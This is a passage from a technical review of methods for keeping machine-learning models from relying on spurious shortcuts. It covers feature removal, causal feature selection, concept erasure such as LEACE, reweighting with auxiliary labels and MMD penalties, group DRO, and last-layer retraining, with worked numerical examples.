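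The InterpretML developers almost always recommend editing the finished model instead of constraining it during training. They make exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where the user is completely sure that the true relationship is monotone, as in some physical systems. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* demonstrates such an edit on a curve for age, using isotonic regression, which replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their weighted average. With equal weights, the values 1, 3, 2 become 1, 2.5, 2.5. The other curves don't change, so they can't absorb the effect that the edit removes. The model may still not be monotone in the edited feature if that feature also appears in a curve for a pair of features.

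Editing a trained model reduces its accuracy, a loss that constrained training can avoid. Suppose training in the two-weight example ends at (−0.5, 1.5) and the expert says that x₁ should never lower the prediction. Isotonic regression flattens the response to x₁, which leaves (0, 1.5). Predictions are now 50% too large, and the squared error on the training data is 0.25. With a constraint during training, the second weight could have settled at a value that fits, such as 1 when the first is 0. The error would then be zero, but that model would depend entirely on x₂.

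Whether to constrain a feature during training or edit its curve afterwards depends on which other features could take over its signal. In the pneumonia data, wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate inputs, and both could carry some of the asthma signal if only asthma were constrained. Editing the asthma curve after training at least prevents them from taking on more of it. In lending, regulated firms may need every feature to have a fixed direction so that they can give applicants a consistent reason for a refusal. One participant in Garve's thread pointed out that a lender can't sensibly tell someone that their debt is both too high and too low. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are the best choice when all features must be monotone, because no unconstrained feature is left to reverse the effect.

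## Does taking an input away stop a model from relying on it?

A model can't respond to an input it never receives. An expert who knows that a feature is irrelevant can delete its column from a table, or blank out part of an image, before training. This is a hard constraint, like fixing w₂ at 0 in the two-weight example, and it requires no penalty strength or extra labels. But the same information may still reach the model through other inputs.

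### The kidney model without its timestamp

In the supplement to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues retrained a kidney-injury model without the timestamp, one of the signals they had altered in their seed experiment. Its held-out performance was 36.8 on the same normalised measure, slightly above the range of 34.6 to 36.6 for the models that had the timestamp. At least one near-optimal predictor therefore works without the timestamp, so the pipeline was underspecified with respect to this feature.

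The researchers then added an output to the network and trained it to predict the time of day from the network's internal state, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The records divide the day into four blocks, and the output predicted the right one 85 per cent of the time. The information probably came from the pattern of laboratory tests, since most patients have a comprehensive panel in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have smaller panels at other hours.

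A network can carry information that its predictions ignore, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't prove that the model still used the time of day. D'Amour and colleagues report no test of this model on altered records, so it is unclear whether its decisions depended any less on ward routine. Moving the records to another hour, as they did with the original models, would be a weak test because this model no longer receives the hour directly. Changing the laboratory panels, or testing at a hospital with different routines, would be more informative.

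### What a proxy restores

A proxy is a remaining feature from which a removed one can be partly reconstructed. Suppose the removed feature S agrees with the label in 90 per cent of cases, and a proxy P agrees with S in 95 per cent, whatever the label. P matches the label when both agreements hold or both fail:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Deleting S lowers the shortcut's accuracy only from 90 to 86 per cent. Several proxies recover more of the lost accuracy than one. If three proxies each agree with S in 95 per cent of cases, independently of one another, their majority vote matches S in 99.3 per cent of cases and the label in 89.4 per cent.

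Removing an input can still help if it makes the model rely more on better evidence. Suppose the model also receives a genuine feature, C. All the features have two values, the two labels are equally common, and C is independent of S and P once the label is known. When the features disagree, the most accurate model follows the more reliable one. The table shows what happens if S later agrees with the label in only 10 per cent of cases, so that P agrees in 14 per cent.

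| Accuracy of C | Held-out accuracy with S | Held-out accuracy without S | After reversal, with S | After reversal, without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 86% | 10% | 14% |
| 88% | 90% | 88% | 10% | 88% |

In the first row, the model switches from S to P and is almost as badly wrong as before. In the second, it switches to C, and the removal works. Held-out accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, falling by four points where the removal fails and by two where it succeeds.

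Masking part of an image has the same weakness. Blanking the skin around a mole removes ink and rulers, but a clinic's camera and lighting can affect the colour of every pixel, including those inside the mole. If one clinic sees more cancer than another, the model may still be able to infer the clinic from the remaining pixels and use it to predict cancer.

### Keeping only the causes

An expert can also list which inputs to keep, rather than which to remove, and the causes of the target are natural candidates. If smoking contributes to diabetes through the same biological process everywhere, that relationship should hold in other regions, while the relationship between diabetes and health insurance may depend on local rules. In theory, a model based on the causes has the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes to the inputs if the data contain every direct cause of the target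 and the new setting changes the inputs but not the process that produces the target.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (published as *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*), tested whether this advantage appears in practice. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several domains, or subpopulations, so they could train on some and test on another.

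They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected the feature. A broader set of "arguably causal" features also included plausible causes and features that both affect the target and are affected by it. For diabetes, four of the 25 features were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The broader set had 17, including obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

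In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domains, within the margin of error. A model with more information could be more accurate everywhere and still lose more accuracy in a new domain, so Nastl and Hardt also compared the drops. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features. It was smaller with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

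The narrow selection severely limited the models. It kept only five of 7,491 features for two intensive-care tasks, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. The broader selection is a fairer test of the idea. Its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks, so discarding features did not make the models measurably more stable.

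Some of the features that the theory would discard were useful. In all five tasks with features that were probably effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the original domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, to check whether a different selection would have changed the result. Only a few significantly beat the full set, all in a task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly. Those subsets all lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though the skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly. The researchers could not explain this.

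#### Were these the right shifts?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) covers three of the datasets where the causal models lagged furthest behind. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, had the relationships with the target that changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, the relationship changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the experts had misjudged some causes or that unmeasured factors had affected the relationships, so the theory's assumptions did not hold.

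Nastl and Hardt say much the same about the assumptions and don't dispute the theory, so the reply explains their result more than it overturns it. The reply also shows that the theory is hard to apply in practice, because an expert choosing features for a new hospital usually can't check which relationships will stay stable there.

To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

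y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r holds the features they designate non-causal, and s is 1 in training. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1 and b has length 1, a model with all features has a squared error of 1, against 2 for a model with x alone. When s changes to −1, the first error rises to 5 and the second stays at 2.

Popular test datasets may contain few shifts of this kind. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading datasets and found that, on most of them, models with higher held-out accuracy also do better after the shift. They argue that the shifts in such datasets don't disturb spurious correlations in a way that harms models relying on them, so the datasets can't be used to identify those models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues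 (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that pooling different kinds of test example can also produce this pattern and hide the harm.

#### How large a shift must be

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best features depend on the size of the shift. A model predicts a target from two causes and two symptoms. The causes together give one estimate of the target, and each symptom gives another. The three estimates have independent errors with variance 1, so the best prediction is their average, which has a squared error of 1/3. If one symptom's readings rise by t, the average moves by t/3 and the error becomes 1/3 + t²/9.

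| Shift in one symptom (t) | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

Using only the causes beats using every input once t exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the symptom's noise. Excluding only the unstable symptom does so once t exceeds about 1.2. Here it is most useful to know which relationship will change, and a list of causes doesn't include that.

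If the expert is unsure which features to use, a few labelled examples from the new setting can help. Kostin and colleagues train one model for each plausible set of features, then use the new examples to choose between the models or combine them. The number of examples required is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the good and bad candidates. Large shifts widen this difference, so they require few examples. They prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better when there are two candidates. In an experiment on gene activity, however, a standard test for stable feature sets accepted none, so the researchers had to start with all 512 possible subsets.

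### Removing a concept from the internal representation

An expert can't remove "ink" or "gender" from images or text by deleting a column, as they could with a table. But a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. A developer who has examples labelled for a concept can look for the directions in the space of representations that predict the concept, and remove them.

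*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the representation x, using a weight vector w. The method then removes the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − w(w · x)/(w · w).

That classifier can no longer detect the concept, but a new one often can by using other directions. The developer repeats the two steps until linear classifiers perform no better than chance.

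A representation with two coordinates shows why one step may not be enough. Suppose both coordinates average 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the two cases are equally common. The coordinates vary independently and normally around these averages, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The best linear classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second and is right in 87 per cent of cases. After the projection, a new classifier is still right in 65 per cent. A second round removes all information about the concept, along with everything else in the representation.

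Mean projection removes the direction that joins the two averages, here (1, 1). This hides the concept from linear classifiers in one step and leaves one dimension intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word representations. Mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less, but INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

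LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest possible change. The method, from *LEACE* (2023), requires the new representation to have zero covariance with the concept. Among all linear maps with an added constant that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the smallest average squared change. In the form given by *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the solution is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ),

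where μ is the mean of the representation, Σ is its covariance matrix, and the plus sign marks an inverse that ignores directions with no variation. From right to left, the formula rescales the representation so that every direction varies equally, uses the projection P to pick out the part associated with the concept, scales that part back and subtracts it. In the two-coordinate example, the average squared change is 3.6, against 4.5 for mean projection.

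#### What the guarantee leaves out

These methods aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear model can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess, under standard losses such as logistic loss. To see how much this permits, suppose a representation consists of the correct diagnosis y and the presence of ink z. Each is 1 or −1 equally often, and the two agree in 90 per cent of cases. Their correlation is then 0.8, and LEACE reduces the representation to the single quantity y − 0.8z.

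| Diagnosis y | Ink z | Share of cases | y − 0.8z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1.8 |

The average is zero both with and without ink, so logistic regression trained to detect ink would learn a weight of zero. But each of the four values corresponds to one combination of diagnosis and ink, so a nonlinear model could recover the ink perfectly. Even the sign of the number matches the ink in 90 per cent of cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that nonlinear networks may still recover an erased concept, and that equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking examples by it. In practice the leak may often be small. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) reports that linear projections seem to work well even when the later predictor is nonlinear.

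The same example shows how erasure can damage the main task. Before erasure, a linear regression could read the diagnosis directly from y, with no error. After erasure, its best prediction is y − 0.8z, which has a squared error of 0.64 and depends on ink in the wrong direction. This happens because the correct diagnosis is correlated with ink in these data, so requiring predictions to be uncorrelated with ink rules it out.

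*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which erasure appeared to remove useful information, and develops SPLINCE, a method that preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. In the ink example, SPLINCE would only rescale y − 0.8z, because no other linear combination of the two numbers is uncorrelated with ink. A better requirement here is that the averages with and without ink match among patients with the same diagnosis. Keeping y and deleting z satisfies it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes this kind of constraint within each group of the task, but fitting it requires labels for both the concept and the task.

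Requiring zero covariance also means removing weak associations as completely as strong ones. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case in which LEACE erases an entire representation because the concept has as many dimensions as the representation and every direction covaries with it, in some cases only weakly. An expert who defines a concept too broadly may therefore erase the evidence along with the shortcut.

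### Re-expressing an input instead of removing it

Some inputs are essential but change their meaning between settings, as humidity does in climate models. Storms and clouds are too small for the grid of a global model, so researchers train neural networks to estimate their effects from the temperature and humidity in each grid cell. The training data come from one climate, but researchers often want to predict another. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, or about 70 per cent more after eight degrees. A humidity value that meant saturated air in the training climate may therefore mean fairly dry air in the warmer one, which also contains values absent from the training data.

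The model could not do this task without humidity, so Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, which is that amount as a share of what the air can hold. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising parcel of air would be, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries from the surface. As the climate warms, the new inputs keep similar ranges and their relationship to storms changes less.

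The researchers trained networks on simulations of a cold climate and tested them on a much warmer one. Networks with the original inputs made large errors in the warm climate, while those with the transformed inputs remained accurate. The approach worked in three atmospheric models. These tests compared individual predictions with simulated data, which is an easier test than running a network inside a climate model, where its errors can accumulate.

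This test includes the distribution shift that matters, unlike the experiment with the kidney model's timestamp. The researchers also had an unusual advantage, because physics describes how warming changes the inputs. Medicine offers some similar opportunities. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury by comparing a patient's current level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with earlier levels. If a new laboratory's instrument reads 10 per cent too high, the error cancels out in the ratio between two values from that laboratory, but it remains in full if the earlier value came from a different one.

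## How can labels for an irrelevant factor teach a model to ignore it?

Experts can delete or rescale an input only if they can say where the irrelevant information is, and in a photograph it may affect thousands of pixels. It is often easier to note whether each training picture contains ink, or to copy the patient's sex from the hospital's records. These notes are auxiliary labels, extra annotations that describe something other than the target and are usually available only during training. When an auxiliary label describes a nuisance factor, developers can use it to discourage a model from depending on that factor.

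To teach a model to ignore a nuisance factor, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight the training examples so that the target and the factor become independent. They also penalise internal representations that differ systematically with the factor. They derive both steps from a diagram of how the data arise.

### A causal diagram and a family of shifts

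Let X be an image, Y its label, such as the type of bird shown, and V a nuisance factor, such as the background. In the diagram, arrows run from both Y and V to X, because the bird and the background together determine the pixels. Neither Y nor V causes the other, but they may be correlated because of something unobserved, such as where the photographers worked. Makar and colleagues also assume that Y affects the image only through certain features, X*, and that some function of the image recovers X* exactly. For birds, X* might be shape and plumage. The second assumption would fail if reeds in the background hid part of the bird.

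The shifts they consider change how often each background appears with each type of bird (P(V | Y)), but not how common each type is or how birds and backgrounds produce images. Under one such distribution, 95 per cent of birds have their usual background, and under another only 5 per cent do.

A model that uses only X* has the same expected loss, or risk, under every distribution in the family, because its risk depends on the joint distribution of X* and Y. This equals P(Y)P(X* | Y), and neither term changes across the family.

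Y and V are independent in one member of the family, P°. There, the background provides no information about the bird beyond what X* provides, so the best predictor on P° uses X* alone. This predictor is also the best of all those whose risk is the same across the family, because any of them with lower risk on another member would also have lower risk on P°. If X* doesn't identify the bird with certainty, a model that also uses the background may still do better where the bird and background are strongly correlated.

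### Weights that remove the correlation

The training data don't come from P°, but weights can imitate it. Let r(y, v) be a model's average loss on images with label y and nuisance value v, which is the same throughout the family. The model's risk is the sum of P(y, v) r(y, v) over all combinations on the training distribution, and the sum of P(y)P(v) r(y, v) on P°. Multiplying each example's loss by

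u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

turns the first sum into the second. Suppose both types of bird and both backgrounds are equally common, and bird and background agree in 90 per cent of images. Each common combination makes up 45 per cent of the data and gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Each rare combination makes up 5 per cent and gets a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5. In 100 images, the 45 waterbirds on water then count as 25, and so do the five waterbirds on land.

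The formula fails if a combination never occurs, so the training data must include examples of each. Weighting also makes training noisier, because five images now account for a quarter of the loss. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σu)²/Σu², 100 images with these weights are equivalent to about 36 with equal weights.

When the auxiliary label is continuous or has several dimensions, developers can't just count combinations. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting instead. A classifier learns to distinguish the actual pairs of Y and V from pairs made by shuffling V. If it gives a pair probability p of being shuffled, that pair's weight is p/(1 − p). In the bird example, a rare combination makes up 5 per cent of actual pairs and 25 per cent of shuffled ones, so p is 5/6 and the weight is again 5.

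### The discrepancy penalty

Makar and colleagues divide the network into a representation φ(x) and a final classifier h. On P°, X* is independent of the background, so a representation containing only X* has the same distribution on land as on water. They measure any difference between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a large set of smooth functions of the representation, the MMD is the largest difference in any function's average between the two backgrounds. If the set is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

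For a suitable set of functions, nobody has to search. The squared MMD depends only on a similarity score between pairs of examples, here k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²/2γ²), which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = mean of k over pairs with V = 0 + mean of k over pairs with V = 1 − 2 × mean of k over mixed pairs.

If every land image has the representation 0, every water image has the representation 1, and γ is 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.79. If half the representations for each background are 0 and half are 1, all three means are equal and the result is 0.

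The full training loss combines the two steps, using the weights in the means as well:

Σ uᵢ × loss(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α × MMD²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This is a soft constraint. Makar and colleagues prove that, under further technical conditions, a model whose MMD on P° is at most τ has a risk anywhere in the family less than 2τ above its risk on P°.

A network can overfit the penalty, making the two distributions match on the training images but not on new ones. The researchers therefore choose α and γ in two steps. They first compute the weighted MMD on each of five validation folds and discard every model whose average differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05). They then pick the remaining model that predicts best.

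### Why the penalty needs the weights

Without weights, the penalty pushes a model away from the correct answer. Suppose a model ignores the background, and let a be the share of waterbirds that it labels as waterbirds and b the share of landbirds that it labels as waterbirds. If bird and background agree in 90 per cent of images, the model labels 0.9a + 0.1b of the water images as waterbirds and 0.1a + 0.9b of the land images. These shares are equal only if a = b, which means the model can't tell the birds apart. A model could also satisfy the penalty by using the background in the wrong direction, as the representation did after LEACE erased ink. With the weights, both shares become (a + b)/2, so an accurate model that ignores the background satisfies the penalty.

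Used correctly, the penalty may also reduce the data needed. Makar and colleagues show that, for linear models on P°, it limits the weights along one direction, the difference between the average land image and the average water image. The best predictor doesn't use this direction, so the limit excludes only worse models. Let B₁ be the largest extent of the images along this direction and B₂ their largest extent at right angles to it. With n examples, a standard upper bound on how well the models can fit noise is proportional to √(B₁² + B₂²)/√n without the penalty and to B₂/√n when the MMD must be zero. If B₁ is 4 and B₂ is 3, the second bound needs only 36 per cent as many examples for the same value. These are upper bounds, so the actual saving could be quite different. But they suggest that the penalty helps most when the nuisance factor dominates the image, as backgrounds often do.

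### Waterbirds and chest X-rays

Researchers usually test such methods on Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds appear on land. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on each background, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure accuracy on them.

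Makar and colleagues made their own version with gulls and warblers. It had 90 per cent agreement, and they flipped 1 per cent of the labels at random. Over 20 simulations, their full method held up best as the test data moved away from the training correlation. Removing one component at a time showed that the weighted penalty contributed most.

They also trained on images in which bird and background were already independent. The penalty still improved performance, as expected from the argument about data requirements, but these images used a hand-picked set of clear backgrounds. With the original backgrounds, which include small ponds that mostly reflect trees, no method was clearly best on the uncorrelated data.

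Their second test used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The task was to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs, with sex as the nuisance factor. The researchers removed X-rays of healthy women until 90 per cent of the women had pneumonia and 90 per cent of the men did not. Healthy women then made up 2.5 per cent of the training images, and the formula gives each of those images a weight of 7. In the shifted test, half of each sex had pneumonia.

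| Training method | AUROC, shifted test | AUROC, no shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weights and penalty (full method) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Penalty within each class | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| REx, which penalises unequal losses between groups | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The comparison with ordinary training probably exaggerates how much the method reduces reliance on the shortcut. A model that relies on sex should do well when the correlation is unchanged, but ordinary training did much worse than weighting even in that case, and its results varied widely over the five simulations. Weighting alone is a better baseline. Adding the penalty to it raised AUROC under shift from 0.69 to 0.75, about three standard errors, and lowered it by 0.01 without shift. The full method's AUROC was still 0.10 lower under shift than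 without it, so the method reduced the model's dependence on sex but did not eliminate it.

A more recent benchmark gives less support for adding a penalty. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images in which sex and diagnosis agreed 95 per cent of the time, then tested them with the correlation reversed. Ordinary training scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing the data by repeating examples of the rare combinations raised this to 0.84, and the best combination of rebalancing and a penalty reached 0.85. The penalty helped more on retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the nuisance factor, where the same combination scored 0.98 and rebalancing alone scored 0.90.

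MMD performed poorly in this benchmark, where adding it to rebalancing lowered the chest X-ray score to 0.77. But this is weak evidence against Makar and colleagues' penalty, which uses MMD to compare images of men with images of women. Müller and Berens' network has one part of the representation for the disease and another for sex, and their penalty compares the distributions of the two parts. If the parts were exact copies, their distributions would match and the penalty would be zero, although each part would reveal everything about the other. Distance correlation, the more successful penalty, does measure dependence between the parts.

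Müller and Berens also found that models with similar scores can have different representations. With rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify sex from the disease part of the representation in 67 per cent of balanced test images. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54 per cent.

### Does the label cause the input?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what an expert would like to require of each example. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the nuisance factor Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

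f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For instance, a review's predicted star rating should not change if the film were a romance instead of a comedy. Developers can sometimes approximate the other version of a review by editing its text, but ordinary data contain only one version of each example. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that a counterfactually invariant model must meet on ordinary data. They found that these conditions depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

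A film's rating comes before the text of the review and shapes it, so the label causes the input. As with ink and diagnosis in the LEACE example, predictions should therefore be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

Helpfulness votes, by contrast, depend on the text, since readers vote after reading it. Suppose sentiment should not affect predicted helpfulness, but book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote more readily. A sound model might judge a review by its topic. If topic is unrelated to sentiment, the model's predictions are independent of sentiment across all reviews, but not among reviews with many votes. A review on a dull topic that still received many votes is more likely to be about a book, and therefore to be positive. A penalty that compared reviews within each class would penalize the sound model for this dependence.

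| How the data arise | Predictions should be independent of the nuisance factor |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Within each class |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the nuisance factor | Overall |
| The input causes the label, and the way the sample was selected creates a purely spurious link | Within each class |

An MMD penalty can enforce either condition. In the bird and X-ray examples, the label causes the input, so the within-class penalty is valid without weights. Makar and colleagues' weights make the overall penalty valid too. They suspect that their version works better in practice because the within-class penalty divides each training batch into four groups. With a batch of 16 images and a class that makes up 10 per cent of the data, the within-class penalty would compare two distributions using about two images.

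Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a spurious signal about the review's score, then switched the signal in the test texts. With the within-class penalty, which is correct for this task, the switch changed only 1.4 per cent of predictions, and the penalty had little effect on accuracy. The overall penalty reduced the share to 2.8 per cent at best, and strong versions greatly reduced accuracy. In another task where the label caused the text, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than it was without a penalty.

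The correct penalty also helped when the correlation between sentiment and the label changed. On the helpfulness task, the unpenalised model did worse than chance once the correlation reversed strongly enough. Models with the correct penalty were more stable but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because opposite changes to individual predictions can leave the overall distribution the same, much as they cancel out in a partial-dependence curve. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes some later, distributional definitions, which require only that the distribution of outcomes stay the same.

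Counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment can't use this extra detail, even if detail predicts helpfulness in every setting. An expert therefore has to decide whether the model should use effects that pass through the nuisance factor.

### Training for the worst group

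Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses the same labels without a penalty on the representation. Sagawa and colleagues take the groups that define worst-group accuracy and minimise the loss of the worst one during training:

minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

The algorithm gives each group a share of the total weight. After each step it increases the shares of groups with high losses, rescales all the shares to sum to 1, and updates the model, with each group's influence proportional to its share. Unlike Makar and colleagues' weights, which depend only on how common a combination is, these shares also depend on the model's loss on it.

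At first the method often failed, because a large network can fit every training example. Once every loss is close to zero, so are the maximum and the average, and the two objectives no longer differ. Sagawa and colleagues found that they had to prevent a perfect fit to the training data, either with an unusually strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

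| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

These restrictions made ordinary training worse for the rarest groups. When a network can't fit all the data, minimising the average loss gives up accuracy on the groups that contribute least to it.

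Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the researchers added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, choosing C on validation data. After further tuning, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds, against 88.0 per cent for training that sampled all groups equally often and 63.7 per cent for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0 per cent with ordinary training to 93.5 per cent with group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, equal sampling had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 per cent, below the 66.4 per cent of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7 per cent.

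Researchers now mostly use group DRO as a baseline for newer variants. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested it on predicting from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Worst-group accuracy was 8 per cent with ordinary training, 56 per cent with group DRO and 61 per cent with the paper's own variant. Both methods improved greatly on ordinary training, but random guessing would score 50 per cent in every group.

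The objective protects against changes in the groups' sizes but assumes that each group's contents stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this assumption by changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, while the paper's variant, which also accounts for changes within groups, remained accurate. Group DRO also needs discrete groups, and *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* notes that it often struggles when a group has few examples.

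### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network learns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives evidence that this may be unnecessary. It took ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey. Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent for a network trained with 95 per cent agreement between bird and background, and from 38.4 to 94 per cent for one that had never seen a bird on the wrong background. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode this when it was present.

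Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. The developer takes held-out examples with nuisance labels, keeps all of the smallest group and the same number from each other group, and fits a logistic regression to the network's features. The background no longer predicts the bird in this balanced set, so the regression tends to give it little weight. This takes minutes, and the rest of the training data need no nuisance labels.

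| Method | Nuisance labels required | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The last two methods have similar worst-group accuracies, but the comparison is not quite equal because last-layer retraining learns from the balanced validation set, which group DRO uses only for tuning. Implementation details also matter a good deal, since the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds is 11 points higher here than in Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison.

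Later studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both initial training and retraining, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining tended to improve worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Variants that seemed to work without nuisance labels had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. Hill and colleagues still rank retraining on fully balanced groups as the best last-layer method. They also note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

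A new last layer can only recombine features that the network has already learned. If one feature responds to both the bird and the water, no choice of weights can separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues met a similar limit when they tried to make an image classifier rely on shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21 to 34 per cent, whereas training the whole network on such images produced a share of 81 per cent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy in the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

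## Do extra prediction targets and training-only information steer what a model learns?

Auxiliary labels can also describe information a model should learn from, rather than nuisance factors. A radiologist's written report, a laboratory result that arrives days later and a note of a bird's beak type all contain information related to the main label. Developers can train the model to predict this information, or give it to a second model that helps train the first.

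### A second target on a shared representation

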